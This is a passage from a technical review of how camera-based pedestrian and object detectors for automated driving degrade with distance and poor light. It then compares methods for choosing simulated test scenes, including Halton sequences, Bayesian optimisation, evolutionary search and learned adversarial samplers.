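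A typical detector reduces the resolution further by turning the image into feature maps, which are grids whose cells each hold a list of numbers describing one patch of the image. The maps often have one cell for every 8, 16 or 32 pixels in each direction. In the shrunk image, the pedestrian at 50 m is about two cells tall and less than one cell wide on the finest of these maps. On the coarsest map, each cell corresponds to 1,024 pixels, and the pedestrian fills 85 of them. At 100 m, the pedestrian fills 21 pixels, or 2 percent of the cell, so the cell mostly describes the road or wall behind them.

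A network can still detect small objects, because it can learn to preserve small patterns and most designs use the finest map to detect them. But at 100 m, two people standing 1 m apart are less than 5 pixels apart in the shrunk image and may share a cell.

### What poor light does to the image

A camera sensor counts photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies with a standard deviation of √N. Suppose a pedestrian's coat reflects 5 percent less light than the road behind it. In daylight, a pixel showing the road might collect 10,000 photons. The coat is then 500 photons darker, and the noise is about 100. With a hundredth of the light, the coat is 5 photons darker and the noise is about 10. The contrast is still 5 percent, but the noise now hides it in a single pixel. The sensor's electronics add more noise, which makes dim images even worse.

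A hundredfold drop in light from day to night is realistic. In *Using Simulation to Quantify the Performance of Automotive Perception Systems*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2023) simulated daytime scenes with about 10 to 200 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface) and night scenes with about 0.1 to 1 lux. When they varied the light in small steps for one camera, detection improved with more light up to about 10 lux and hardly at all beyond that.

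A camera can use a longer exposure in the dark, but at 60 frames per second it has only about 16 milliseconds per frame. In *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) trained a car detector on simulated city scenes and measured its range at different exposures, defined as the distance at which its average precision fell to 0.5. Average precision combines misses and false detections over all confidence thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1. In dim scenes, an exposure of 12 milliseconds gave a range of about 130 m, while much shorter exposures gave 35 m or less. In bright scenes, the best exposure was a hundred times shorter and gave a range of 140 m, and poorly chosen exposures reduced the range less, to 125 m or 100 m.

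Long exposures also blur whatever moves across the image. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second, the image from the camera with a 1,142-pixel focal length shifts by about 6 pixels during a 16-millisecond exposure. A pedestrian at 20 m is 34 pixels wide and stays recognisable, but at 100 m the pedestrian is only 7 pixels wide, so the blur is almost as wide as the person.

A detector can also miss objects when an image has both bright and dark areas, because one exposure has to cover both. In one scene from Liu, Lian and colleagues, the camera set its exposure by the centre of the image, which contained a shiny white car. The exposure was therefore short, and the detector missed a red car in the shadow of a building. When the researchers combined three exposures of the same scene, the detector found the red car. A low sun ahead of the car can similarly leave a pedestrian in shadow underexposed,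 and light scattered inside the lens can also reduce contrast.

Detectors can perform much worse when the sun is low, but the available measurements do not separate glare from other causes. *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), a master's thesis written in cooperation with Volkswagen, tested six detectors on 145,518 rendered images and 500 real ones. On rendered images from just after sunrise or just before the end of sunset, F1 was about 10 percent lower than in the daytime, but those images were also darker and more orange. Too few images contained lens flare to measure its effect. On real photographs, *Worsening Perception* (2021) reports a mean average precision of 0.79 in good conditions, 0.64 in late afternoon and 0.27 at sunset. It was 0.59 with heavy water droplets on the camera. Each set of photographs showed different scenes, so some of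 the difference may come from what was on the road.

After dark, most of the light on a pedestrian may come from the car's headlights. Like any small light source, a headlight illuminates an object a quarter as brightly when the distance doubles. Dipped headlights also point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, so they may light a distant pedestrian's shoes but leave the upper body dark.

Objects that give off light can be easier to detect at night than in the daytime. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) describes tests with a flashing blue light at fixed distances. The system detected the light consistently up to about 40 m in the daytime. At night, when the light stood out more, the range grew to as much as 60 m. Beyond that distance, the light was too small in the image to detect. Such lights can also make the vehicle that carries them harder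 to detect. In *PaniCar* (2025), the confidence of the detector Faster R-CNN for a car with flashing emergency lights was highest at 10 m. It was lower at 30 m and also at 3 m, where the lights saturated much of the image.

### Distance and darkness together

Noise matters less when an object covers many pixels, because random errors partly cancel out. If a pedestrian covers n pixels, the difference from the background stands out from the noise √n times more clearly than in a single pixel. For the coat that is 5 percent darker than the road, the ratio in a single pixel was 5 in daylight and 0.5 at night. Multiplying by √n, and treating the whole box as coat, gives the following ratios for the full image:

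| Light | Pedestrian at 50 m | Pedestrian at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 115 | 58 |
| Even, dim street lighting | 12 | 6 |
| Headlights only | 12 | 3 |

Suppose a detector needs a ratio of at least 8. It finds the pedestrian at 100 m by day and at 50 m by night, but misses them at 100 m by night. Neither distance nor darkness alone causes a miss in this example, but together they do. The combination is worse under headlights, because their light weakens with distance. Real detectors do not have a single threshold like this, but distance and darkness can together use up whatever margin a detector has in good conditions. Distance can also limit how many misses darkness adds. If a detector already misses 80 percent of distant pedestrians by day, darkness can raise that miss rate by at most 20 percentage points.

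The simulation by Liu, Shah and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They placed one car on a country road at six distances from 25 to 200 m, with 50 scenes for each distance, and rendered the scenes by day and by night for 13 cameras. The detector was YOLOv5, trained on everyday photographs. Its average precision fell with distance for every camera, and differed more between day and night than between cameras. Sharper cameras detected cars farther away, but the gain in range was smaller at night. This fits the photon arithmetic, since smaller pixels each receive less light. The detector had no special training for night scenes, and the simulation left out motion, so the size of the night-time loss may not carry over to a real vehicle.

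### Miss rates by day and night

Tests on photographs confirm that detectors miss more pedestrians at night. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors, all from 2021 or earlier, on 8,311 street images from four datasets. They included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, and counted a pedestrian as detected only if the predicted box had an IoU above 0.5 with the labelled box. The table gives the percentage of pedestrians missed.

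| Detector | Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Adults | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| YOLOX | Adults | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| MGAN | Adults | 27.9 | 49.7 |
| ALFNet | Adults | 26.5 | 65.1 |
| Average of all eight | Adults | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Average of all eight | Children | 41.3 | 63.2 |

The averages combine two groups of detectors that darkness affected very differently. At night, the miss rate for adults rose by 2 to 7 percentage points for the four general-purpose detectors and by 22 to 39 for the four designed for pedestrians. The study doesn't report false detections, so some of the gap between detectors may come from how readily each one reports a pedestrian. The day and night images also come from different mixes of cities and cameras, and one dataset counts dawn and dusk as day.

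Children's smaller size in the image is a likely reason for their higher miss rate. No pedestrian whom all eight detectors missed had a box taller than 400 pixels or wider than 200, and no child's box exceeded those limits either. But Li, Chen and colleagues did not compare children with adults of the same height in the image, which would have shown whether size explains the whole difference.

*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for two detectors, Pedestron and YOLO26, on EuroCity Persons, a collection of street photographs from European cities. The score is the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false detections per image. This allows detectors to be compared even if their confidence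 scores differ. The last column shows the score after further training on 4,000 real night images.

| Detector | Pedestrians | Day | Night | Night, after night training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestron | Clearly visible | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Pedestron | Small | 10 | 17 | 11 |
| Pedestron | Partly hidden | 24 | 31 | 22 |
| YOLO26 | Clearly visible | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| YOLO26 | Small | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| YOLO26 | Partly hidden | 22 | 36 | 28 |

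Night training removed at least half of the increase in most rows. Much of the increase therefore came from the detectors' lack of training on night images, not from missing information in the images. A tester who finds night-time misses in a simulator should check what the detector was trained on before attributing them to the camera.

Night worsened detection equally for small and clearly visible pedestrians, raising Pedestron's score by 7 points and YOLO26's by 6. These results therefore do not show that darkness is especially harmful to small pedestrians. The effect was larger only for partly hidden pedestrians, and only with YOLO26, whose score rose by 14 points.

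Photographs are poorly suited to detecting the combined effect of distance and poor light, because people have to mark the true boxes by hand. If an annotator can't see a distant pedestrian in the dark, that pedestrian goes unlabelled, and the detector isn't penalised for missing them. Liu, Shah and colleagues consider accurate labelling of night scenes very difficult and perhaps impossible. To estimate how many objects can be lost this way, Liu, Lian and colleagues kept only the cars in their simulated city scenes that were large enough for a person to recognise. This removed 24 percent of the cars, most of them distant or largely hidden. A simulator's ground truth includes every pedestrian, however dark the image, so it can reveal misses that labelled photographs leave out, but it also includes some pedestrians whom no camera could show.

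### Why contrast is hard to blame

*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) concluded that small pedestrians are hard to detect because they cover few pixels. The researchers examined Checkerboards, then a leading detector, which used hand-designed image features and decision trees instead of a neural network. At a setting that allowed one false detection per ten images, they sorted its 148 misses by hand and found many small and partly hidden people. The small pedestrians were often blurred or badly exposed, so the researchers suspected that poor image quality was the cause. But neither blur nor low contrast went with low confidence scores, although one would expect low contrast to do so if noise hides low-contrast pedestrians.

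Later studies of neural networks had similar results. Li, Chen and colleagues divided their images into three levels of contrast and found no consistent pattern in the miss rates. Smajić tested 21 possible causes of failure and rejected overall brightness, overall contrast and the pedestrian's contrast with the background.

The choice of measure may explain much of this. Li, Chen and colleagues measured contrast over the whole image, so a dark street with a few bright lamps can score highly even if the pedestrian is almost invisible. Smajić's last measure compares how much the brightness varies within the pedestrian and within the background. A plain dark coat in front of a plain white wall is easy to see but could score close to zero. Smajić also measured the strength of the edges along the pedestrian's outline, and detection fell by about 50 percent where the outline was faintest, on both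 rendered and real images. This roughly fits the noise argument, since noise and darkness both weaken outlines. Neither of Smajić's datasets contains true night scenes, so the link to darkness remains an inference.

### Distance or pixel size

Smajić rated the effect of distance as medium on both datasets, and the effect of box height as medium on rendered images and high on real ones. The two findings are related because distance largely determines box height. If distance matters only through the number of pixels, a longer lens or a higher resolution would solve the problem. Suppose a detector begins to miss people when they are less than 25 pixels tall. With the 1,142-pixel camera, they fall below that height at about 78 m, or at 31 m if the detector shrinks the image to a width of 640 pixels. A limit in metres therefore applies only to one combination of camera and image size.

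Liu, Lian and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by shrinking the sensor's pixels from 6 to 1.5 micrometres. They kept the field of view the same and trained a new detector for each camera. The distance at which average precision fell to 0.5 doubled, from 55 to 110 m. With the smaller pixels, a car at a given distance spanned four times as many pixels, so the range would have quadrupled to 220 m if it had depended only on that number.

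The shortfall could have several causes. Each small pixel collects a sixteenth of the light, and the lens blurs details smaller than about 1.5 micrometres. Distant cars are more likely to be partly hidden, and the training images contained fewer of them. Training also affects the gain from smaller pixels. In an earlier study from the same group, *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications* (2019), reducing the pixel size from 6 to 3 micrometres added only about 5 m. The same change added about 40 m with separately trained detectors. The earlier detector was trained on photographs from other cameras, which may be why it made little use of the extra detail.

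Doubling the focal length makes a pedestrian at 100 m as tall in the image as one at 50 m was with the original lens, but it narrows the field of view from 70 to 39 degrees. A child at the kerb 10 m ahead and 5 m to the side is then outside the image. A longer lens also doesn't compensate for weak headlights or fog between the car and the pedestrian.

Simulator tests usually change a pedestrian's distance and size in the image together, but a tester can separate the two. Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, used CARLA to save images of pedestrians placed one at a time on a road, at distances from 5 to 50 m. The road, weather and light stayed the same, but pedestrians farther away appeared smaller. Doubling the focal length whenever the distance doubles keeps the pedestrian's height in pixels the same. If the detector still misses more people at 100 m than at 50 m, their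 height in pixels cannot be the reason. Repeating the comparison at night, with headlights as the only light, would show how many of the additional misses come from the weaker light.

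## Methods for choosing which scenes to test

Changing one factor at a time works when the tester already suspects a cause, such as distance. A search for unknown weaknesses has to vary many factors together, which produces too many combinations to render, so the tester needs a method for choosing a small sample. Some methods choose all the scenes in advance, while others use active sampling, in which earlier results guide the choice of the next scene.

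### Random draws, grids and Halton sequences

The simplest method draws each parameter at random from its range. Because the draws are independent, some scenes land close together and leave gaps elsewhere. For example, a tester might vary the distance to a pedestrian from 10 to 90 m and the sun's height from −10° to 80°. Four distance bands and nine bands of sun height divide this space into 36 equal boxes. If the tester draws 36 random scenes, about 13 boxes will be empty on average.

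A grid with one scene per box covers every box but includes only four different distances. If the sun's height doesn't matter, the tester has run the same four tests nine times each. Stopping a grid early also leaves part of the space untested.

A Halton sequence avoids both problems. To get the first parameter, the tester writes the scene's number in base 2, reverses the digits and puts them after the point. Scene 6 is 110 in base 2, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. The second parameter uses base 3, where 6 is 20 and becomes 0.02, or 2/9. Scaling the two fractions to the ranges above gives a distance of 10 + 80 × 3/8 = 40 m and a sun height of −10 + 90 × 2/9 = 10°. Each further parameter uses the next prime number as its base.

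| Scene | First fraction | Distance | Second fraction | Sun height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 50 m | 1/3 | 20° |
| 2 | 1/4 | 30 m | 2/3 | 50° |
| 3 | 3/4 | 70 m | 1/9 | 0° |
| 4 | 1/8 | 20 m | 4/9 | 30° |
| 5 | 5/8 | 60 m | 7/9 | 60° |
| 6 | 3/8 | 40 m | 2/9 | 10° |

These six scenes have six different distances and six different sun heights. The sequence also fills the space evenly. The last two base-2 digits of a scene's number determine its distance band, and the last two base-3 digits determine its sun-height band. Any 36 consecutive scene numbers include every combination of these digits once, so each of the 36 boxes gets exactly one scene.

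Discrepancy measures how uneven a set of scenes is. For a box J inside the space of parameters, it is the difference between the box's share of the scenes and its share of the volume:

```
D(J) = | scenes in J / all scenes − volume of J / total volume |
```

If a box J takes up a quarter of the space but contains only 10 of 100 scenes, D(J) is 0.15. The discrepancy of the whole set is the largest D(J) for any box. With n random scenes, the discrepancy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, while with a Halton sequence in a few dimensions it shrinks almost as fast as 1/n.

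*Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019), a tool for programming driving tests, uses a related measure called dispersion, the volume of the largest empty box. It generates continuous parameters such as light and fog with sequences that keep dispersion low. It draws discrete choices, such as the number of lanes, at random and aims only for every combination of any k settings to appear somewhere in the test. With N on/off settings, 2ᵏ × (k ln N − ln δ) random scenes achieve this with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For ten settings, 37 scenes are enough to be 99 percent sure of covering every combination of any two, while covering every combination of all ten takes 1,024.

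When a Halton sequence covers many parameters, some of them can rise together in the early scenes. The seventh and eighth parameters use bases 17 and 19, so their values in the first 16 scenes are 1/17, 2/17, 3/17 and so on, and 1/19, 2/19, 3/19 and so on. If these parameters are fog and the sun's height, the tester can't tell their effects apart. Shuffling the digits fixes this. The tester can also use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are scenes and uses every slice once, in random order.

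### The 2017 Berkeley study

Dreossi and colleagues used a Halton sequence to choose the car's position, its depth and the image contrast for their 1,000 pictures. The program shrank the car as it moved towards the vanishing point, where the sides of the road appear to meet.

The researchers plotted each detector's confidence and IoU at the car's position on the road. The plots showed a blind area for YOLO on the far left, in addition to its decline with distance and SqueezeDet's blind spot on the right. Outside that blind spot, SqueezeDet, a detector designed for driving, generally scored well on both measures. The even spread of scenes helps because a weak area shows up clearly only when successful detections surround it.

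The plots leave out contrast, and the researchers report no effect of it on either detector. Because the program pasted a flat image of the car onto a photograph, it could resize the car but not relight it or show it from a new angle. A real car on the right of the road shows more of its side when it is near than when it is far away, so SqueezeDet's blind spot may come partly from the pasted car looking odd there. A driving simulator removes this problem because it redraws the car for each position.

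### Gaussian-process search

Dreossi and colleagues also proposed an active method, although they reported results only for the Halton pictures. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the detector's score for untested scenes and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The model assumes that similar scenes get similar scores. The next scene is the one with the lowest plausible score, which gives the method its name, lower confidence bound:

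```
μ(u)  = m + k(u)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ (y − m)
σ²(u) = k(u,u) − k(u)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(u)

next scene = the u that minimises μ(u) − √β × σ(u)
```

Here u is a possible scene, y is the list of scores so far, m is the score the tester expects before any tests, and s² is the variance of random noise in the scores. K contains the covariances between the scores of the tested scenes, and k(u) contains the covariances between the score of u and each of those scores. The prediction μ is m plus a weighted sum of the tested scores' deviations from m, with the largest weights usually on scenes similar to u. The uncertainty σ grows with distance from the tested scenes.

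Suppose the score is the detector's confidence for a pedestrian, with 0 for no box. It was 0.9 at 20 m and 0.5 at 60 m. Before testing, the tester expected 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and assumed a correlation of 0.61 between scores 20 m apart and 0.14 between scores 40 m apart. Ignoring noise, the formulas give these rounded predictions for three possible distances:

| Distance | Predicted score μ | Uncertainty σ | μ − σ | μ − 2σ |
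|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 80 m | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 100 m | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

With √β = 1, the tester renders the scene at 80 m, where the model predicts the lowest score. With √β = 2, uncertainty has more weight, so the tester instead chooses 100 m, where the model's prediction is least certain. If the tester chooses 80 m and the score is 0.1, the prediction for 100 m drops from 0.67 to 0.28, and 100 m becomes the next choice. Increasing β therefore spreads the search out from known failures.

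The score matters as much as the formula. If the tester records only "found" or "missed", every result is the same until the first miss, so the model has no data on which scenes are closer to a miss. Confidence or IoU can decline before then. But confidence drops abruptly to 0 when the detector stops returning a box, and a model that assumes smooth changes fits such drops poorly.

Bayesian optimisation is the name for searches that fit a model of this kind and use it to choose the next test. A few have involved image-based detectors. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) applied one to a neural network that detects runways in simulated images. The search alternates between exploring the space, refining the edge of the failure region and sampling inside it. Li and colleagues describe earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who varied the brightness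 and contrast of everyday photographs and modelled a detector's performance with a Gaussian process. Li and colleagues look for the settings at which a detector only just meets its requirement, instead of the worst settings.

### Bayesian optimisation against simpler methods

Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, compared five ways of choosing scenes for a self-driving car in CARLA. They varied rain, cloud, time of day, traffic and the stretch of road, and could also blur or partly cover the cameras. Two of the methods were new:

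- Random Neighborhood Search draws scenes at random until one has a high risk score. It then draws more scenes close to that one, and returns to the whole space once the neighbourhood contains six similar scenes.
- Guided Bayesian Optimization fits a Gaussian process to the risk scores and picks the scene with the highest upper confidence bound, μ + √β × σ, because here a high score is bad. It looks only at scenes that satisfy certain constraints. Rain, for example, may change by at most 5 points on CARLA's 100-point scale from one scene to the next.

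Each method chose 250 scenes. The last column follows from the other two.

| Method | High-risk scenes | Total time | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 56% | 309 min | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 323 min | 31 |
| Halton | 71% | 315 min | 34 |
| Random Neighborhood Search | 83% | 332 min | 38 |
| Guided Bayesian Optimization | 92% | 897 min | 15 |

Guided Bayesian Optimization had the highest share of high-risk scenes but found only half as many per hour as random draws. It took about 2.3 minutes longer per scene than random draws, while a simulation took about 1.3 minutes. At these rates, it would find more high-risk scenes per hour than random draws only if each simulation lasted about six minutes or more. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute the delay to the Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of results. However, an ordinary computer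 can do the matrix calculation for 250 results in a fraction of a second, so most of the delay probably came from other parts of the software. The method also had an advantage over random draws because the researchers started it with the random sampler's results.

The constraints make sense for a drive in which the weather changes gradually, but they slow the search when the scenes are separate, because going from dry weather to the heaviest rain takes at least 20 steps.

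These results concern the risk to the whole vehicle, not a detector's misses. The risk score combines an estimated chance of collision with actual violations, such as running a red light. Violations were rare, and Random Neighborhood Search, not the Bayesian method, found the most scenes with them. Two thirds of random draws produced a high-risk scene, so the comparison can't show which method is best at finding rare failures.

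Ramakrishna and colleagues also report that their two methods produced more diverse scenes. They calculated diversity by grouping the scenes into clusters and measuring how much the average risk differed between clusters. The score was 0.632 for Guided Bayesian Optimization, 0.193 for Random Neighborhood Search and 0.07 for Halton. But a Halton sequence spreads scenes out on purpose, so it forms few clear clusters, with similar average risks. The higher scores therefore show that the new methods concentrated on certain areas, not that they covered more kinds of failure.

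More recent results for Bayesian optimisation are less impressive when compared with random draws, although they look much better than earlier ones. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that plans overtaking manoeuvres, varying the speeds of two cars and the gap between them. A full grid of 1,331 simulations revealed two kinds of failure: the car left the road, or the planner found no solution. One kind occurred 56 times and the other 52, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. With Thompson sampling, Bayesian optimisation found at least one example of each kind in fewer than 100 simulations on average. Thompson sampling draws one random curve that fits the results so far and tests the scene where that curve is worst.

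Awasthi and colleagues stopped each search once it had found an example of both failures, but ran the grid to the end, and concluded that their method is far more efficient than the grid. Random draws from the same grid would find both failures after about 37 simulations on average. The researchers then added three parameters, including wind and road friction, and ran a grid of 19,800 simulations, which produced 720 failures of one kind and 6,174 of the other. Random draws from this larger grid would need about 28 simulations. The Bayesian method used 30 just to set up its model, and one of its runs took 472. The study gives no evidence that Bayesian optimisation beats random sampling on this problem.

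The rule for choosing scenes affects what a search finds. When the researchers replaced Thompson sampling with a greedier rule, which picks the scene most likely to produce a worse result than any so far, the search missed one kind of failure in 5 of 10 runs. In those runs, the score was how far the car strayed sideways, which is a poor indicator of whether the planner will find a solution. Alternating between two scores, one for each kind of failure, made the six-dimensional search more reliable.

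### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search works with a group of scenes, called a population, and needs no statistical model. It scores every scene, selects the most dangerous ones as parents and produces new scenes from them. Crossover combines the parameters of two parents. If one parent has a pedestrian at 70 m and a high sun, and the other has a pedestrian at 40 m and the sun at 5°, their offspring might have the pedestrian at 70 m and the sun at 5°. Mutation then makes small random changes, such as moving the pedestrian to 66 m. The new scenes form the next generation, and the process repeats.

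*Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in the SVL simulator. A pedestrian crossed the street from the right in front of the car. The search varied the pedestrian's path and speed, the colours of the road users, the weather and the time of day, using mutation but no crossover. Scenes scored higher when the car travelled far and stayed close to other road users, and each collision added 1,000 to the score.

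With a limit of 200 simulations of about ten seconds each, the evolutionary search found twice as many collisions as random draws. Its collision scenes also differed slightly more from each other. With every parameter scaled to run from −1 to 1, the average distance from one scene to the others ranged from 4.1 to 4.7, compared with 3.2 to 4.2 for random draws.

The simulator sent Apollo the true positions of all objects, so despite the paper's title, the experiment did not test whether Apollo could detect pedestrians in camera images. The collisions came from later stages, such as planning and braking. Many did not recur when the researchers reran the same scene, because Apollo does not always respond the same way. This is a particular problem for evolutionary search, because a chance collision receives the bonus of 1,000 and variations of that scene can then take over the next generation.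 Testers can reduce the problem by rerunning each promising scene before using it as a parent.

Evolutionary searches can also take a lot of computing time. The default settings of *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a tool that distorts a simulated car's camera images, allow up to 7,500 tests, which would take about 21 hours at ten seconds each. *SimFusion* (2026) reduces computing time by using a trained predictor to select which scenes need a realistic but computationally demanding simulator and which can run in a less demanding one.

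Parameters without a natural order are also difficult to mutate, because a "small" mutation has no meaning when the options are "fog", "blur" and "snow". *PerturbationDrive* solves this by ranking the types of distortion by how strongly they affect driving. A tester could rank CARLA's weather presets the same way, although a ranking based on one detector may not suit another.

### Learned adversarial samplers

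A neural network can learn to generate scenes that make a detector fail, instead of a search finding them one by one. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) trained such a network to generate scenes in which the detector YOLOv3 fails. They placed one object, such as a truck or a bicycle, in the middle of a city scene in the 3D program Blender. They described each image with eight parameters, including the camera's distance and angle and the direction of the light. They counted it as a failure if the detector's confidence in the correct class was 0.3 or less.

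The researchers first rendered 20,000 random scenes for each of 12 classes of object and kept the 100 with the lowest scores. They then trained two networks against each other. The generator turned random numbers into scene parameters, and the discriminator was trained to distinguish these parameters from those of the 100 worst scenes. Training continued until the generator produced new scenes that resembled the worst ones. In a variant called boosting, the researchers added the generator's scenes to the pool from which they selected the next training set. The table gives the percentage of each method's 250 test scenes in which YOLOv3 failed.

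| Method | Bicycle | Motorbike | Truck | Average of 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 13.3 | 38.8 | 73.8 | 45.7 |
| Gaussian-process regression | 17.6 | 43.6 | 83.6 | 45.3 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 48.0 | 52.0 | 75.6 | 56.1 |
| Learned sampler | 44.0 | 45.2 | 90.8 | 74.5 |
| Learned sampler with boosting | 65.8 | 82.0 | 100 | 80.5 |

The learned sampler produces more failures per scene, but these percentages don't account for the renders used to train it. For bicycles, the boosted sampler's 250 test scenes contained about 165 failures. Random sampling would find that many in about 1,240 renders, far fewer than the 20,000 used to train the sampler. Training the sampler makes sense for someone who needs thousands of failing images, for example to retrain the detector, but not for someone who wants a first look at the detector's weaknesses.

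The advantage also shrank when there were few parameters. In a separate test of a self-driving program in CARLA, Hamdi and colleagues varied only the weather and the camera's height and tilt. Gaussian-process regression and the boosted sampler both caused failures in every test scene.

YOLOv3 failed most often when the camera looked down on the front or rear of an object. A camera behind a windscreen seldom has this view of a truck. A sampler that learns from the worst scenes will exploit any unrealistic parameter range the tester allows, so the ranges need to match the vehicle's camera position and operational design domain.

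### One worst scene or many kinds of failure

A search for the lowest score tends to return many versions of the same failure. Suppose a detector's scores fall to 0.05 for pedestrians beyond 80 m at night, and to 0.25 for pedestrians 15 m away with a low sun behind them. A search that minimises the score will mostly produce scenes with the distant pedestrians and may never reach the nearby ones, although a car has much less time to react to them. All 150 failures in a report from such a search could come from one weakness. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that a search should find failures across the whole range of scenes in which the system fails.

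One alternative is to sample from the distribution of failures. If p(x) is the probability of a scene x in ordinary driving, the failure distribution is:

```
p(x | failure) = p(x) / P(failure)   if the system fails in scene x
p(x | failure) = 0                   otherwise
```

This method samples from the ordinary mix of scenes with all the successes removed. If 30 percent of failures in that mix involve a low sun, about 30 percent of the sample will too. The method therefore returns failures in proportion to how common they are, however extreme their scores. Unlike a search for the worst scene, it requires an estimate of p(x), the distribution of scenes in the ordinary mix.

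In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) compared random simulation with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. They varied the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. About ten of the 20,000 random simulations (0.05 percent) ended in a collision, and measurement errors misled the car in all of them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a sampling method that calculates how small changes to the inputs would bring the car and the pedestrian closer together. Of its 20,000 samples, 78 percent were collisions. Some involved measurement errors, while in others the pedestrian moved sideways, and in extreme cases the pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped.

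The 20,000 samples took 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the random simulations. Part of the extra time came from starting the method at 20 different points, because a single run can get stuck on one kind of failure. The method also needs a simulator that can calculate the effect of small input changes exactly. Delecki and colleagues' simple model could do this, but standard driving simulators such as CARLA do not do it for their rendered images. The experiment did not use camera images or an object detector.

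Other samplers learn the distribution without such calculations. The cross-entropy method, a common one, repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the worst scenes so far and draws new scenes from it. It works poorly when failures form separate groups. In one scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it produced too few failures in two areas and far too many of a rare kind between them. A diffusion model, a network that gradually turns random noise into samples, matched the true distribution better. Up to 21 percent of its samples caused a collision. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports that its diffusion method matched the failure distribution better than the baselines did on problems with as many as 1,200 dimensions.

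A compromise that takes less computation is to keep the worst scene of each type. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) describes the best-known version, MAP-Elites, which divides the results into cells and stores the best solution in each. With five distance bands and four levels of light, a tester would have 20 cells and keep the lowest-scoring scene in each. The pedestrian at 15 m would then stay on the list even though scenes at 80 m score lower. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) used this approach on robots that work beside people and found several distinct failures, including one in which the robot and the person moved toward the same object. However, the tester has to choose the categories. If the detector also misses people in dark coats, a grid of distance and light will not separate these failures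 from the rest.

A search can also have two goals. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of image changes that harm a system's performance while altering the image as little as possible. It keeps a combination unless another is better on one goal and at least as good on the other. On a problem with many such trade-offs, it scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly it found them all, compared with 0.557 for a greedy search and 0.510 for random draws.

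### When random sampling is the better choice

Random sampling is hard to improve on when failures are common and tests are quick. If a kind of failure occupies a share p of the space, about 3/p random scenes give a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once. The time this takes depends on the length of each test. The table's ten-second test is like those of Ebadi and colleagues, and its 15-minute test is like Hamdi and colleagues' drives in CARLA.

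| Share of scenes that fail | Random scenes needed | At 1 second each | At 10 seconds each | At 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 8 hours | 31 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 312 days |

A test of an object detector may need only one image per scene, so it often belongs in the one-second column. An active search is more useful for long drives and rare failures, especially if a few parameters affect the score smoothly. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (2026) uses Bayesian optimisation to vary only when a pedestrian starts to cross, and acknowledges that a simple grid would also have worked.

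Random scenes have other practical advantages. Many computers can render them at the same time, while a basic Gaussian-process search waits for each result before choosing the next scene. The tester can also reuse the images to test a second detector, whereas images from an active search would be concentrated on the first detector's weaknesses. Random scenes also give a direct estimate of how often the detector fails in the tester's mix of scenes. If it fails in 60 of 1,000 scenes, the estimated rate is 6 percent, give or take 1.5 points. The share of failures in an active search does not estimate this rate unless the tester corrects for how the search chose its scenes.

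Halton or Latin hypercube scenes keep most of these advantages and usually leave fewer gaps, so they are a sensible first step with only a few continuous parameters. *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017), a study of general software testing, found that a simple hill-climbing search covered its target area best, but that random sampling did surprisingly well. It advises against using a genetic algorithm by default. A tester using an active search can reserve part of the budget for random scenes. If these reveal a kind of failure that the search missed, the search has concentrated on too small an area.

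## Finding the boundary between passing and failing conditions

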